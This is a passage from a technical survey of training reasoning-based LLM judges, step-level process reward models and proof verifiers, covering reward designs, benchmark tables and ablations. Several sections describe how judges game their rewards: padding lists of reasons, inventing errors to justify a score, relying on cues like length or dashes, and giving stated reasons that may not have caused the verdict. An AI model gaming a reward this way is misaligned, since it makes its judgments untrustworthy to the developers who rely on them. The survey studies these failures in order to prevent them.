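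StepFun, the company where many of these researchers work, used a MetaRM to train the judge for its language model. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026) describes the MetaRM as an extra verifier that lowers the judge's reward when a correct preference rests on flawed logic. DeepSeek's meta reward model has a similar name, but it filters finished judgments before a vote. In a test over 200 steps of reinforcement learning, the version with StepFun's MetaRM did 0.5% to 3% better on every benchmark. This is useful evidence that the idea works in developing a large model, but the range is too broad to show how much the verifier contributes.

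### RightDiff

A preference between two responses often depends on only a few of the differences between them. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *RIGHTDIFF*, train a judge to find those differences before it decides. The judge writes four parts in a single output:

1. It lists differences between the responses, quotes the relevant passages, and marks each difference as material or immaterial. Errors and broken instructions are material. Length and decoration are immaterial unless the prompt asks for them.
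2. It turns the material differences into a rubric.
3. It compares the responses on each criterion.
4. It weighs the results and names the winner.

The judge can thus note that one response is longer without treating length as a reason to prefer it.

A 397-billion-parameter Qwen model wrote the examples for the warm start, and Chen and colleagues discarded those with the wrong verdict or with quotations that didn't appear in the responses. The Qwen model worked in separate steps and wrote the rubric from only the prompt and the list of differences, which made it harder to invent criteria that favoured one response. The trained judge, however, writes its rubric with both responses in view.

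After fine-tuning on 50,000 examples, the judge trained with GRPO on 5,000 pairs that it had judged correctly in two to six of eight attempts. The larger model's material differences and criteria served as the reference evidence. If the reference has $K$ points and the judge makes $M$ claims, only the first $\min(M,K)$ claims count. A matching model pairs them one to one with the reference points, and the reward is

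$$R=\left(\frac{1}{K}\sum_{\text{matched pairs}} s\right)\times R_{\text{verdict}}$$

where $s$ is the score of each match. For the emails about the tap, there are three reference points, so the judge's fourth reason would be ignored. The two matches in first and third place would earn $2/3=0.67$. This limit closes the loophole of adding reasons at the end.

The table shows how an 8-billion-parameter judge did with different rewards. "Unsupported" is the share of correct verdicts without matching evidence, and the last column is the average number of differences the judge listed.

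| Training | RewardBench | RM-Bench | Unsupported | Differences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warm start only | 84.2 | 73.5 | 11.5% | 3.2 |
| Verdict reward only | 85.4 | 71.8 | 21.6% | 2.5 |
| Verdict and evidence rewards added | 85.1 | 74.0 | 10.2% | 3.8 |
| Full reward without the limit | 85.8 | 75.2 | 6.8% | 8.1 |
| Full reward without one-to-one matching | 85.5 | 74.5 | 9.4% | 3.5 |
| Full reward | 86.1 | 76.1 | 5.1% | 3.3 |

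Training on the verdict alone raised accuracy on RewardBench but lowered it on RM-Bench, where style can mislead a judge. One would expect this if the judge had learned to rely on superficial cues. Without the limit, the judge exploited the loophole and listed more than twice as many differences. Adding the two rewards instead of multiplying them gave credit for good evidence even when the verdict was wrong, and worked less well. The differences among the last four rows on RewardBench could be due to chance, but those on RM-Bench are larger.

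Chen and colleagues also tested the judge on HelpSteer3 pairs where the annotators agreed. Its recall of the reference evidence was 68.3% after the warm start. Verdict-only training lowered recall to 54.1%, while the full reward raised it to 79.6% and raised accuracy from 74.5% to 77.7%. But a Qwen model wrote this reference evidence too, so high recall partly reflects how closely the judge resembles its teacher's model family.

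RightDiff averaged 81.1% over RewardBench and RM-Bench, more than any other judge in the paper's comparison. That comparison leaves out some stronger judges, including a larger one from the Qwen team, with 14 billion parameters, that scored 86.7% on RM-Bench, compared with 76.1% for RightDiff.

### The cost of human reasons

Few preference datasets include written explanations, and collecting them is expensive. Wang and colleagues argue that annotators should explain their choices anyway, because doing so makes them more careful, and that splitting the explanations into points adds little work. This helps with new datasets but not with the large existing ones that contain only labels.

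RM-NLHF trains a scalar model to predict the bonus, so that it needs only a small number of human comments. The model learns from the pairs that have comments, supplies the bonus for the other pairs, and keeps learning as the judge changes. In the RM-NLHF experiments, this worked about as well as having human comments for every pair. Giving the bonus only where comments existed worked worse than giving no bonus. The full method made each training step 26% longer at 7 billion parameters and 17% longer at 32 billion.

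A strong model can also write the reference reasons, as in R-Align and RightDiff. For most of R-Align's data, Gemini 3 Pro received the label and explained why the preferred response was better. This carries the same risk of shortcuts as DeepSeek's hinted sampling. Wang and colleagues are sceptical of model-written reasons because even the best models recover only about 40% of the points people make.

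*Judging the Justification* (Sun, Bai and colleagues, 2026) introduces DeCert, a method that scores judgments without reference explanations. It scores a judgment on whether the responses support its claims, whether it covers the important issues, and whether its verified claims favour the declared winner. Another model lists the important issues in advance, without access to the judgment. Sun and colleagues use the scores for supervised fine-tuning and DPO, not reinforcement learning. Some DPO pairs contain two correct judgments, one with better reasons than the other.

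An 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 judge trained with DeCert scored 76.2% on RM-Bench and 52.0% on JudgeBench, compared with 73.5% and 48.3% when trained on verdicts alone. Its agreement with human reasons on the HelpSteer3 test pairs was 0.262, up from 0.206 before training, although the training used no human reasons. Human explanations are therefore not essential, but DeCert depends even more heavily on other models to check the judge's work.

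### Errors in the matching

Each of these rewards is only as reliable as the model that computes it. Wang and colleagues scored the same judges with a fairly weak matching model and a much stronger one, and the two sets of scores were almost perfectly correlated ($R^2=0.983$). This supports using the measure to rank judges, but gives weaker support for using it in training, because errors that cancel out in an average can still mislead the judge on individual pairs.

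Two small studies checked individual judgments against people's assessments. On 49 examples, the RM-NLHF group found that GPT-5 mini was right 86% of the time when it compared the judge's main criticisms with human ones, but only 49% when it assessed the judge's criticism without the human ones. On 53 examples, Lai and colleagues found that Gemini 3 Pro agreed closely with people (F1 score of 0.90). Gemini was too expensive to use during training, so they used gpt-oss-120b instead, which agreed with Gemini on HelpSteer3 with an F1 score of 0.84.

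A matching model can also reject a good reason because the reference contains a different one. Lai and colleagues acknowledge this but think it is rare, because strong models usually give the reference reasons. On HelpSteer3, only about 12% of the correct verdicts by GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 failed the check when those models reasoned at length. Gemini 3 Pro had the lowest failure rate, at 5.6%, but it had also written the references and done the checking, so the measure probably somewhat favours its way of explaining a preference.

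### Whether the stated reasons caused the verdict

A reason can be correct, and match the reasons people give, without having influenced the judge's choice. The judge might favour a response for its length and then find a real error in the other one to justify the choice. It would receive the same combined reward as if it had chosen because of the error. This can happen even when the judge writes its reasons before its verdict.

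In *Faithful or Fabricated?*, Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026) tested whether irrelevant information could change judges' decisions. They prompted five models with 7 to 9 billion parameters to compare pairs of summaries, mostly paraphrases of each other. Each summary was labeled as written by either a language model or an older program. When the judges saw false labels first and then the true ones, they changed their verdicts 76% to 85% of the time. Asking them to consider accuracy, completeness, conciseness and fluency barely helped.

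The rate fell to between 5% and 22% when the judges had to write down evidence first and then score the summaries using only that evidence. But with this method the judges called most of the paraphrases equal even without labels, so they had fewer preferences to reverse. None of these judges had received the training described here, so the experiment shows that the problem exists in ordinary prompted judges but not how common it is in trained ones.

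Sun and colleagues tested trained judges more directly by changing an important issue in one response and checking whether the judge's reasons changed with it. DeCert raised the share of reasons that changed accordingly from 64.5% to 88.9% for a Llama judge and from 87.2% to 93.4% for a Qwen judge. The reasons therefore depended more closely on the text of the responses. As Sun and colleagues acknowledge, this doesn't establish that the reasons reflect how the judge reached its decision. A more direct test would be to alter the reasons before the judge writes its verdict and see whether the verdict changes.

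## Training judges that check a solution step by step

A verdict on a whole solution doesn't show where the solution went wrong. If a judge can identify an error in the fourth of ten steps, a developer can discard that step and have the policy try again from the third. Judging each step also exposes solutions that reach the right answer through bad reasoning.

A model that scores each step is called a process reward model. Most are classifiers, which read the problem and the steps so far and output a label or a number. A step judge writes an analysis of the step before giving its verdict. In *R-PRM*, She, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained an early step judge with supervised fine-tuning and then DPO. It scored 70.4 on ProcessBench, compared with 58.5 for a classifier trained on the same human labels.

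ProcessBench contains about 3,400 solutions to maths problems, and experts marked the first wrong step in each faulty one. The judge has to identify that step, or report that a solution has no errors. The score is the harmonic mean of its accuracy on faulty solutions and its accuracy on correct ones, so a judge that approves everything scores 0.

### Cutting a solution into chunks

In *STEPWISER*, Xiong, Zhao and colleagues (2025) trained step judges by reinforcement learning without human step labels. They first had to decide what counts as a step. Developers often split solutions at blank lines, which can separate a sentence from the equation it introduces. A line such as "for the second term, we have:" then becomes a step with nothing to judge.

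A 70-billion-parameter Llama model divided the policy's correct solutions into chunks, following rules that each chunk should serve one purpose, follow one line of logic, and end when the work moves to a new phase. The policy trained on these divided solutions until it could mark chunks as it wrote. The 7-billion-parameter policy then produced 6.8 steps per solution instead of 9.9 and was just as accurate, which left fewer steps to label. The chunks also improved the judge. A 1.5-billion-parameter version scored 36.2 on ProcessBench, compared with 31.0 when solutions were split at blank lines.

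### Labels from sampled continuations

To label a chunk, the policy finishes the solution 16 times from the end of that chunk, and a program checks the final answers. The share of correct answers, $Q_i$, estimates the chance of success after chunk $i$. The same procedure one chunk earlier gives $Q_{i-1}$. The labeling took about 14 days on eight A100 GPUs for the larger policy.

Xiong and colleagues compared three ways to turn these estimates into labels.

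- The absolute rule calls a chunk good if $Q_i>0$, meaning that at least one continuation succeeded.
- The ratio rule calls it good if $Q_i/Q_{i-1}>\gamma$. They set $\gamma$ to 0.8 for the 1.5-billion-parameter model and 0.7 for the 7-billion one.
- The effective-reward rule calls it good if $Q_i+\alpha(B_i-B_{i-1})>0$. Here $B=1-(1-Q)^4$ is the chance that at least one of four continuations succeeds, and $\alpha$ is 0.4 for the smaller model and 0.8 for the larger.

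Suppose 6 of 8 continuations succeed before a step and 2 of 8 succeed after it. Then $Q$ falls from 0.75 to 0.25 and $B$ falls from 0.996 to 0.684, a drop of 0.3125.

| Rule | Calculation | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Absolute | 0.25 is above 0 | good |
| Ratio | 0.25 / 0.75 = 0.33, below both thresholds | bad |
| Effective reward, larger model | 0.25 − 0.8 × 0.3125 = 0 | bad |
| Effective reward, smaller model | 0.25 − 0.4 × 0.3125 = 0.125 | good |

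The step cut the chance of success by two-thirds, but it still counts as good under the absolute rule. It falls exactly on the borderline under the effective-reward rule for the larger model.

Labels can also be wrong by chance. If a harmless step leaves the success rate of continuations at 50%, the ratio rule with $\gamma=0.7$ and 16 continuations will still label the step bad about 17% of the time.

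### Training StepWiser

The judge reads the problem, the earlier chunks and the new chunk, writes an analysis, and ends with "Positive" or "Negative". GRPO samples four judgments per chunk and gives a reward of 1 to each one that matches the label. Before training, Xiong and colleagues discarded examples of the more common label until there were equal numbers of both. With the smaller model, the absolute rule had labelled 70% of chunks good.

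The larger judge soon began to give the same verdict in all four samples, which left GRPO with no training signal, and progress stopped after about 200 steps. Raising GRPO's upper clipping limit from 1.2 to 1.28 helped because it let unlikely tokens gain probability faster.

The table compares StepWiser's ProcessBench scores with those of classifiers that learned from the same labels through supervised training.

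| Labels | Classifier, 1.5B | StepWiser, 1.5B | Classifier, 7B | StepWiser, 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute | 27.2 | 36.1 | 38.9 | 53.8 |
| Ratio | 24.1 | 36.2 | 35.7 | 60.5 |
| Effective reward | 29.2 | 34.8 | 39.7 | 61.9 |

StepWiser beat the classifier in every pairing. Relative labels were clearly better than absolute ones only for the larger judge, although Xiong and colleagues conclude that they are consistently better. Taking a majority vote of eight judgments added another 1.3 to 2.2 points for the larger judge.

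They then removed parts of the method, using the ratio labels.

| Training | 1.5B | 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised classifier | 24.1 | 35.7 |
| Reasoning, fine-tuned on its own correct judgments | 23.1 | – |
| Reinforcement learning without reasoning | 34.3 | 47.9 |
| Reinforcement learning with reasoning, labels not balanced | – | 47.9 |
| Full method | 36.2 | 60.5 |

For the larger judge, reinforcement learning and reasoning each added about 12 points. For the smaller one, nearly all the gain came from reinforcement learning, perhaps because a small model's reasoning about a step isn't very useful. Without balanced labels, the larger judge became too lenient. It got better at recognising correct solutions but much worse at finding errors.

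Better labels can make up for a classifier's lack of reasoning. In She and colleagues' comparison, the 7-billion-parameter classifier Qwen2.5-Math-PRM scored 73.5, well above StepWiser. The classifier's developers had used a language model to filter its continuation labels, which left about 1.8 million examples. The classifier also started from a model specialised in maths, so the labels don't explain the whole difference.

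### Search and data selection

Xiong and colleagues used StepWiser to guide a policy while it wrote solutions. The judge checked each new chunk, and the policy rewrote a rejected chunk up to five times before moving on. The table gives average accuracy on two sets of maths problems, with the best classifier and the best StepWiser judge at each size.

| Policy | Alone | With a classifier | With StepWiser |
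|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 31.2% | 35.2% | 36.9% |
| 7B | 57.4% | 61.5% | 63.3% |

The smaller policy discarded about 885 tokens for every 596 it kept, and the larger one about 295 for every 653. These counts exclude the judge's own reasoning, which adds considerably to the compute required.

StepWiser can also choose training data. The policy writes several solutions to each problem, a program keeps those with the right answer, and the judge picks the one whose chunks score highest on average. The 7-billion-parameter policy's accuracy rose from 60.1% to 63.0% after training on these solutions. It reached 60.9% when solutions were chosen by final answer alone and 61.9% when the best classifier chose them. The two tests have 1,500 problems in total, so StepWiser's lead over the classifier is about one standard error.

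### What a continuation label measures

A continuation label measures the chance of reaching the right answer from a step, not whether the step is correct. The earlier solution wrongly multiplied the exponents and so counted 6 positive divisors of 72, but some continuations will list the divisors, find 12, and correct the mistake. If the policy recovers like this one time in five, at least one of 16 continuations will succeed 97% of the time, and the absolute rule will label the wrong step as good.

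A correct step can also be labeled bad. Listing the divisors one at a time is a valid method, but a small model may leave one out. If choosing that method lowers the success rate enough, the step is labeled bad under the relative rules. The label therefore depends on which policy writes the continuations, since a stronger policy recovers from more mistakes and completes more approaches that are valid but difficult.

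*Process Rewards with Learned Reliability* (2026) defines the quality of a step as the probability of a correct final answer, given the problem and the steps so far. This is a sensible target for search, where the developer needs to know whether to continue from that point, but a poor one for finding the first error. StepWiser prompts its judge to decide whether a chunk contains mistakes, but its labels record the chance of success, so training sometimes penalises the judge for a correct verdict.

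### Learning to judge steps from final outcomes

*Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (Fan, Cong and colleagues, 2026) trains a judge without continuation labels. The judge reasons about a solution, labels every step, and then predicts whether the whole solution is correct. GRPO rewards only that last prediction. Because every token shares the reward, step labels that accompany correct predictions become more likely too.

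This method, called TIPS, raised the ProcessBench score of a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 reasoning model from 60.3 to 85.2 with only 3,200 solutions. It brought the instruction-tuned Qwen3 model of the same size to 77.7, compared with 61.7 for a classifier built on that model with continuation labels.

This seems to contradict Xiong and colleagues, who argued for step labels partly because StepWiser had beaten a judge trained on outcomes alone by 61.9 to 43.9. Differences between the starting models probably explain much of the disagreement. Fan and colleagues' Qwen3 model scored nearly as well before training as StepWiser did afterwards. When they used TIPS to train Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the base of the larger StepWiser, the model quickly got better at predicting outcomes, but its ProcessBench score peaked early and then fell. It had apparently learned to tell that a solution was wrong without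 finding the error. A version of the same model that had been trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1's reasoning improved on both measures.

Fan and colleagues also give a theoretical argument. Let $D$ be the true outcome, $Y$ the true step labels, $Z$ the judge's reasoning, and $R$ the model's internal representation before it starts to reason. If the judge predicts the outcome wrongly with probability $P_e$, then

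$$I(Z;Y\mid R)\ \ge\ H(D\mid R)-H_b(P_e)-H(D\mid Y,R)$$

The left side is the information the reasoning contains about the step labels. The right side combines the uncertainty about the outcome before reasoning, the uncertainty corresponding to the judge's error rate, and the uncertainty that would remain if all the step labels were known. If the outcome starts as a coin toss (1 bit), the judge is wrong 10% of the time (0.47 bits), and the step labels determine the outcome (0 bits), the reasoning must contain at least 0.53 bits of information about the step labels.

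Reasoning can satisfy the bound without locating the error, because establishing only that there is an error somewhere already gives information about the step labels. The benchmark results are therefore better evidence than this result that the judge learns to locate errors.

Training raised the instruction-tuned model's ProcessBench score by 13.9 points when the model wrote out its reasoning, but by only 0.7 points when it gave labels alone. TIPS helped less with agents, where the accuracy of finding the first error rose by 2.5 to 5.4 points. An agent can fail because it never took a necessary action, and then no single step is clearly wrong.

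The large gain on ProcessBench barely carried over to choosing answers. When the reasoning model picked one of eight solutions to each maths problem, it was right 72.8% of the time before TIPS and 73.3% afterwards. A model that can solve most of the problems itself may already recognise the right answer without finding the step where the other solutions failed.

### Step labels from a proof checker

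A proof has no final answer for a program to check, so final outcomes and continuations cannot be used in the usual way to label its steps. *LeanPRM* (Lafuente-Mercado, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) uses Lean, a program that checks formal proofs. A Claude model writes each step of a proof twice, once in ordinary language and once as a Lean command. The model gets no feedback from Lean, so that its mistakes stay in the proof. Steps before the first failed command count as correct, and the failed step and all later ones count as incorrect.

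A command can also fail because the Lean code is faulty, even when the mathematics is sound. A second model call therefore classifies each failure and tries once to repair syntax errors. After filtering, 10,634 proofs with 152,000 labelled steps remained. The judge trains only on the ordinary-language versions of these proofs.

For a proof with an error, let $R_c$ be the share of correct steps that the judge labels correct and $R_i$ the share of incorrect steps that it labels incorrect. With $V=1$ for the right overall verdict and 0 otherwise, the reward is

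$$r=0.7\,R_c R_i+0.3\,V$$

For a proof with no errors, the judge earns the 0.7 only if it labels every step correct.

Suppose a proof has six steps and the last two are wrong. A judge that flags only the sixth has $R_c=1$ and $R_i=0.5$, and earns $0.35+0.3=0.65$. A judge that flags the last three has $R_c=0.75$ and $R_i=1$, and earns 0.825. Flagging all six makes $R_c$ zero, so the judge earns only the 0.3 for the verdict. Multiplying the two shares prevents a judge from doing well by giving every step the same label.

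Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues trained the same 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model with GRPO on these labels and on PRM800K, a set of human step labels. Each benchmark in the table has its own measure, and higher is better.

| Training data | LeanPRM-Bench | Hard2Verify | ProcessBench | PRMBench | IMO-GradingBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48.2 | 37.1 | 74.3 | 42.5 | 53.8 |
| Human labels | 60.3 | 63.1 | 83.0 | 43.3 | 57.0 |
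| Lean labels | 74.7 | 72.8 | 74.9 | 47.4 | 66.4 |

Training on Lean labels worked better than training on PRM800K on every benchmark except ProcessBench, whose short solutions resemble those in PRM800K. ProcessBench also counts a missing justification as an error only if it affects the solution's validity, while Lean rejects any step that isn't fully justified. The advantage of Lean labels could come from their quality, from practice on proofs, or from both, because PRM800K contains ordinary solutions rather than proofs. A model trained with rewards for correct final answers solved far more problems but was no better at checking proofs.

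The Lean labels still contain many errors. Claude Opus 5 checked 30 steps labelled wrong from each of the two most common classes of mathematical error, and found 13 of the 30 sound in each class. It disputed only one of 52 proofs labelled correct. Training on these label errors therefore mostly makes the judge too strict.

Given 16 attempts at an olympiad problem, the judge picked a correct proof slightly more often than random choice did (35.9% vs. 32.4% of the time).

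### Verifiers for whole proofs and invented errors

A verifier can also read a whole proof, list its faults and give one score. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) trained such a verifier on proofs scored by experts. A complete proof gets 1, one with minor errors or omissions gets 0.5, and one with a fatal flaw gets 0. At first, the reward for a well-formed judgment was $1-|s'-s|$, where $s$ is the expert's score and $s'$ is the verifier's.

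A verifier could still earn 1 by correctly scoring a bad proof 0 and supporting the score with an invented error. Shao and colleagues therefore had experts grade the verifier's analyses, and trained a meta-verifier to predict the grades. It checks whether the reported faults are real and justify the score. Its grade $m$, from 0 to 1, multiplies the reward:

$$R=\big(1-|s'-s|\big)\times m$$

The right score with an invented error now earns close to 0. The product works like the rewards for reasons in preference judging.

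The average grade of the verifier's analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and its scores did not become less accurate. But the meta-verifier supplied both the training reward and the final grades, so some of the rise may reflect analyses that get higher grades from it without being more accurate.

The two models can also label new proofs. The verifier analyses a proof many times, and the meta-verifier checks every analysis that reports a fault. If enough analyses with the lowest score pass this check, the proof gets that score. If the meta-verifier confirms none of the reported faults, the proof gets a score of 1. Proofs that fit neither case are discarded or sent to experts. This process replaced human labelling in the last two rounds of training. Using a lot of computation at test time, the resulting proof-writing model scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition, where the best human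 score was 90.

In *AdvancedMathBench*, Kong, Wu and colleagues (2026) measured how rewarding a verifier's reasons affects its verdicts. They trained a 35-billion-parameter model with GRPO, using another model to compare its analyses with experts' analyses. The table gives accuracy in percent on 94 held-out proofs, and the last column is the harmonic mean of the other two. Each row after the second adds to the setup in the row before it.

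| Verifier | Valid proofs | Invalid proofs | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 76.1 | 51.6 | 61.5 |
| Reward for the verdict only | 65.5 | 67.3 | 66.4 |
| Reward for the analysis too | 66.1 | 72.1 | 69.0 |
| More expert labels | 56.8 | 79.8 | 66.4 |
| Repaired proofs added | 81.4 | 77.0 | 79.1 |
| Eight runs, all of which must accept | 79.4 | 85.0 | 82.1 |

The reward for the analysis added 2.6 points, a gain too small to be sure of with so few proofs. The balance of the training data had a larger effect. The extra expert labels were mostly for faulty proofs and made the verifier too strict. Kong and colleagues corrected this by having models repair about 1,200 faulty proofs and adding the results as valid examples.

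Requiring all eight runs to accept a proof rejected few additional valid proofs. The verifier accepted 81.4% of valid proofs in a single run and 79.4% in all eight. If the runs were independent, it would have accepted only 19% all eight times, so the runs must make mostly the same mistakes. Checking a proof repeatedly with one verifier is therefore less of a safeguard than the same number of independent checks would be.

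Rewarding only the verdict can also make training collapse. *ProofVerifier* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that verifiers began to repeat phrases, interrupt themselves or stop abruptly with a verdict. Guessing gives the right verdict half the time, so some of this text earned rewards and became more common. Severe decline often followed within five to ten training steps. Yang and colleagues had another language model check the outputs for these faults, without judging the mathematics, and withheld the reward from the 0.6% to 2% that it flagged.

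Early in training, the verifier accepted proofs in a few words but needed many to explain a rejection. Because GRPO weights judgments equally whatever their length, each token of a short, correct acceptance was reinforced more strongly, and the verifier drifted towards brief acceptances. Weighting every token equally led to long, repetitive output. Mixing the two weightings kept training stable for more than 300 steps. The 32-billion-parameter verifier's accuracy on 238 human-labelled proofs rose from 72.5% to 82.4%.

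A higher score on proofs doesn't necessarily mean that a verifier follows the mathematics better. Mahdavi, Kisacanin and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Generative Verifiers For Natural Language Mathematical Proof Verification And Selection*, showed how easily a verifier can exploit superficial cues. On one public test, they used a simple rule that rejected every proof for a problem that mentioned a triangle and accepted other proofs only if they contained a row of dashes. The rule was right 65% of the time, compared with 61% for GPT-4.1. It worked because language models often fail at geometry, and the models that wrote the most correct proofs often separated sections with dashes.

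They then trained a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 verifier with GRPO on right-or-wrong verdicts. With their default prompt, its F1 score on recent competition proofs rose from 37 to 69. But the untrained model had already scored 69 with a stricter prompt. Much of the gain may therefore come from learning to be strict.

In a second test, on problems with known answers, 60% of the solutions the verifier accepted before training had the right answer, compared with 63% after training, a difference within the noise. Mahdavi and colleagues suggest that the verifier had learned to notice missing justifications and other flaws in presentation more than mathematical errors.

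They also prompted a model to check proofs one step at a time and reject a proof if any step failed. The proofs it accepted were more often correct, but it rejected so many valid ones that overall accuracy fell. Small error rates add up under this rule. If a judge wrongly rejects 2% of sound steps and its errors are independent, a valid 20-step proof has only a 67% chance of passing.

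## Measuring the gain over supervised and scalar reward models

To measure what reinforcement learning adds, a developer should train two judges from the same base model on the same pairs and change only the training method. If the base models differ, or one judge has seen more or cleaner pairs, the result partly reflects that difference rather than the training method.

Even a matched comparison usually changes both the training method and the amount of reasoning before the verdict. A model trained on labels alone gives its verdict immediately, while a judge trained by reinforcement learning first writes hundreds of tokens of reasoning. The gain could come from either difference or both.

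These are the comparisons that come closest to the ideal. Each one uses the same or nearly the same training pairs for both models.

| Judge trained by reinforcement learning | Baseline | Measure | Baseline's score | Judge's score | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RM-R1, 32B | Labels only | Average of three benchmarks | 77.4 | 81.2 | 3.8 |
| JudgeLRM, 7B | Supervised fine-tuning | F1 on PandaLM | 68.0 | 75.1 | 7.1 |
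| J1, 8B | EvalPlanner (DPO) | PPE | 54.1 | 59.8 | 5.7 |
| J1, 70B | EvalPlanner (DPO) | PPE | 67.9 | 69.6 | 1.7 |
| DeepSeek-GRM, 27B | Scalar model | Average of four scores | 68.6 | 69.9 | 1.3 |

### Against supervised fine-tuning

For RM-R1, Chen and colleagues trained the same 32-billion-parameter Qwen model in several ways. Two of the averages below are recalculated from the individual scores because the published averages are slightly wrong.

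| Training | RewardBench | RM-Bench | RMB | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels only, 8,700 pairs | 88.8 | 74.8 | 66.9 | 76.8 |
| Reasoning traces, 8,700 pairs | 89.0 | 76.3 | 72.0 | 79.1 |
| Labels only, all pairs | 90.9 | 75.4 | 65.9 | 77.4 |
| Reasoning traces, then labels only | 91.2 | 76.7 | 65.4 | 77.8 |
| Reasoning traces, then reinforcement learning | 91.4 | 79.1 | 73.0 | 81.2 |

The full recipe beat training on labels by 7.1 points on RMB, 3.7 on RM-Bench and 0.5 on RewardBench. Most of the RMB gain seems to come from reasoning before the verdict. On the same 8,700 pairs, a model trained to imitate reasoning traces scored 5.1 points higher on RMB than one trained on the labels. Training the reasoning model further on labels, which teaches it to answer immediately, lowered its RMB score from 72.0 to 65.4. Training it further with reinforcement learning instead added 1.0 point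 on RMB, 2.4 on RewardBench and 2.8 on RM-Bench.

The traces came from Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3, so RM-R1 was also trained on other models' reasoning, while the labels-only model was not. The versions of RM-R1 without a warm start didn't use these traces, and they scored between 89.5% and 90.8% on RewardBench, depending on the prompt. The labels-only model scored 90.9%, so reinforcement learning without the traces did no better on that benchmark than ordinary supervised training. It might have done better on RMB or RM-Bench, but the ablation covers only RewardBench.

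JudgeLRM had no warm start either. Chen and colleagues compared it with the same Qwen models fine-tuned on the same JudgeLM data. On PandaLM, agreement with people was higher for JudgeLRM, at 78.3% versus 73.6% with 7 billion parameters and 77.7% versus 70.6% with 3 billion. On the JudgeLM test set, which GPT-4 labeled, the gains in agreement were only 1.7 and 0.1 points.

Some of JudgeLRM's advantage over the supervised model may come from reasoning before it scores. In the sample output that Chen and colleagues print, the supervised model gives both scores first and then explains them, so the explanation can't influence the scores.

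JudgeLRM's lead on PandaLM is also weak evidence of how it performs on harder tests. Many of PandaLM's answers come from early models such as LLaMA-7B and OPT-7B, whose mistakes are often obvious. In Chen and colleagues' comparison for RM-R1, JudgeLRM scored 75.2% on RewardBench, 64.7% on RM-Bench and 53.1% on RMB, an average of 64.3%. The 7-billion-parameter RM-R1 built from an instruction-tuned model averaged 73.9%.

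*Judging in Latent Space* (Yuan, Liang and colleagues, 2026) found a similar gap on eight sets of chat and instruction-following pairs. JudgeLRM scored 53.7% and the same RM-R1 model scored 66.4%, with accuracy averaged over both orders of each pair. Neither comparison includes JudgeLRM's supervised counterpart, which may have done even worse.

### Against DPO

J1 and EvalPlanner were trained on the same 22,000 synthetic pairs, so comparing them is a fairly direct test of GRPO against DPO. The table gives the percent accuracy reported by Whitehouse and colleagues. On JudgeBench and FollowBenchEval, a pair counts as correct only if the judge gives the right verdict with the two responses in either order.

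| Test | EvalPlanner 8B | J1 8B | EvalPlanner 70B | J1 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPE, human preferences | 55.5 | 60.3 | 65.6 | 66.3 |
| PPE, checked labels | 52.8 | 59.2 | 70.2 | 72.9 |
| RewardBench | 83.0 | 85.7 | 93.8 | 93.3 |
| RM-Bench | 68.1 | 73.4 | 82.1 | 82.7 |
| JudgeBench | 30.2 | 42.0 | 56.6 | 60.0 |
| FollowBenchEval | 45.3 | 48.3 | 65.4 | 69.3 |

J1's advantage is much larger at 8 billion parameters, partly because DPO worked badly at that size. On PPE, the EvalPlanner model of that size, trained with DPO, scored 54.1%, below the 55.5% of a Llama model of the same size with no judge training. J1 scored 59.8%, which is 5.7 points above EvalPlanner and 4.3 points above the untrained model.

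The lead also depends on how the evaluation handles the order of the responses. On PPE's checked pairs, the smaller J1 was about 6 points more accurate than EvalPlanner in either order. When a judge had to be right in both orders, the lead shrank to 1.8 points (39.1% against 37.3%), because J1 changed its verdict more often than EvalPlanner did when the responses were swapped.

The clearest gain at 70 billion parameters is J1's lead on PPE's checked pairs. The lead is largest in maths (4.3 points) and code (3.8), and only 0.6 points on MMLU-Pro. EvalPlanner's half-point lead on RewardBench is too small to be much evidence of a gain.

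### Against a scalar model

Liu and colleagues trained a scalar model from the same Gemma base as DeepSeek-GRM, using as much of the same data as a scalar model can use. DeepSeek-GRM scored 11.1 points higher on RMB and 4.3 points higher on RewardBench, but the scalar model scored 6.9 points higher on PPE's checked pairs (66.7% against 59.8%) and 3.6 points higher on PPE's human preferences.

Because the results are so uneven, which model leads depends on the choice of tests. The published average treats the two halves of PPE as separate scores and puts the judge ahead by 1.3 points. If PPE counted once, the judge would lead by 3.4 points. Without RMB, the scalar model would lead by 2.1. The judge's lead on the published average also depends on always choosing the most likely next token. With one random sample per item, the judge scored 67.9, slightly below the scalar model.

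More than half of the judge's deficit on the checked pairs comes from programming. It picked the correct program 50.1% of the time, no better than guessing, compared with 68.8% for the scalar model. A model of this kind has trouble reading code closely enough to find a bug, and writing an incorrect critique doesn't help it choose the right program.

Stronger reasoners do better against scalar models. The 70-billion-parameter J1 scored 72.9% on the checked pairs, higher than DeepSeek's scalar model, but 66.3% on human preferences, where DeepSeek's model scored 68.3%. The 8-billion-parameter J1 scored lower than DeepSeek's model on both. Its overall PPE score was also 1.1 points below that of ArmoRM, a scalar model of the same size.

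The 32-billion-parameter RM-R1 built from a reasoning model scored 91.8% on RM-Bench's maths and 74.1% on its code. The best earlier models in the comparison had reached about 73% and 63%. Together these results suggest that written reasoning helps most when judging involves a problem the judge is able to solve. It seems to help little with predicting which of two acceptable chat answers people will prefer.

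### Whether gains follow the need for reasoning

Chen and colleagues tried to measure this relationship directly for the 7-billion-parameter JudgeLRM. They divided part of PandaLM into five domains and had a language model rate how much reasoning each comparison required. The table gives the share of comparisons in each domain that needed reasoning and the gain in F1 points.

| Domain | Needs reasoning | Supervised over base | JudgeLRM over supervised | JudgeLRM over base |
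|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office software | 6.7% | 15.2 | 0.0 | 15.2 |
| Social and professional networks | 11.5% | 8.4 | 1.7 | 10.1 |
| Search | 18.5% | 14.1 | 2.3 | 16.4 |
| Everyday tools | 24.2% | 3.6 | 4.3 | 7.9 |
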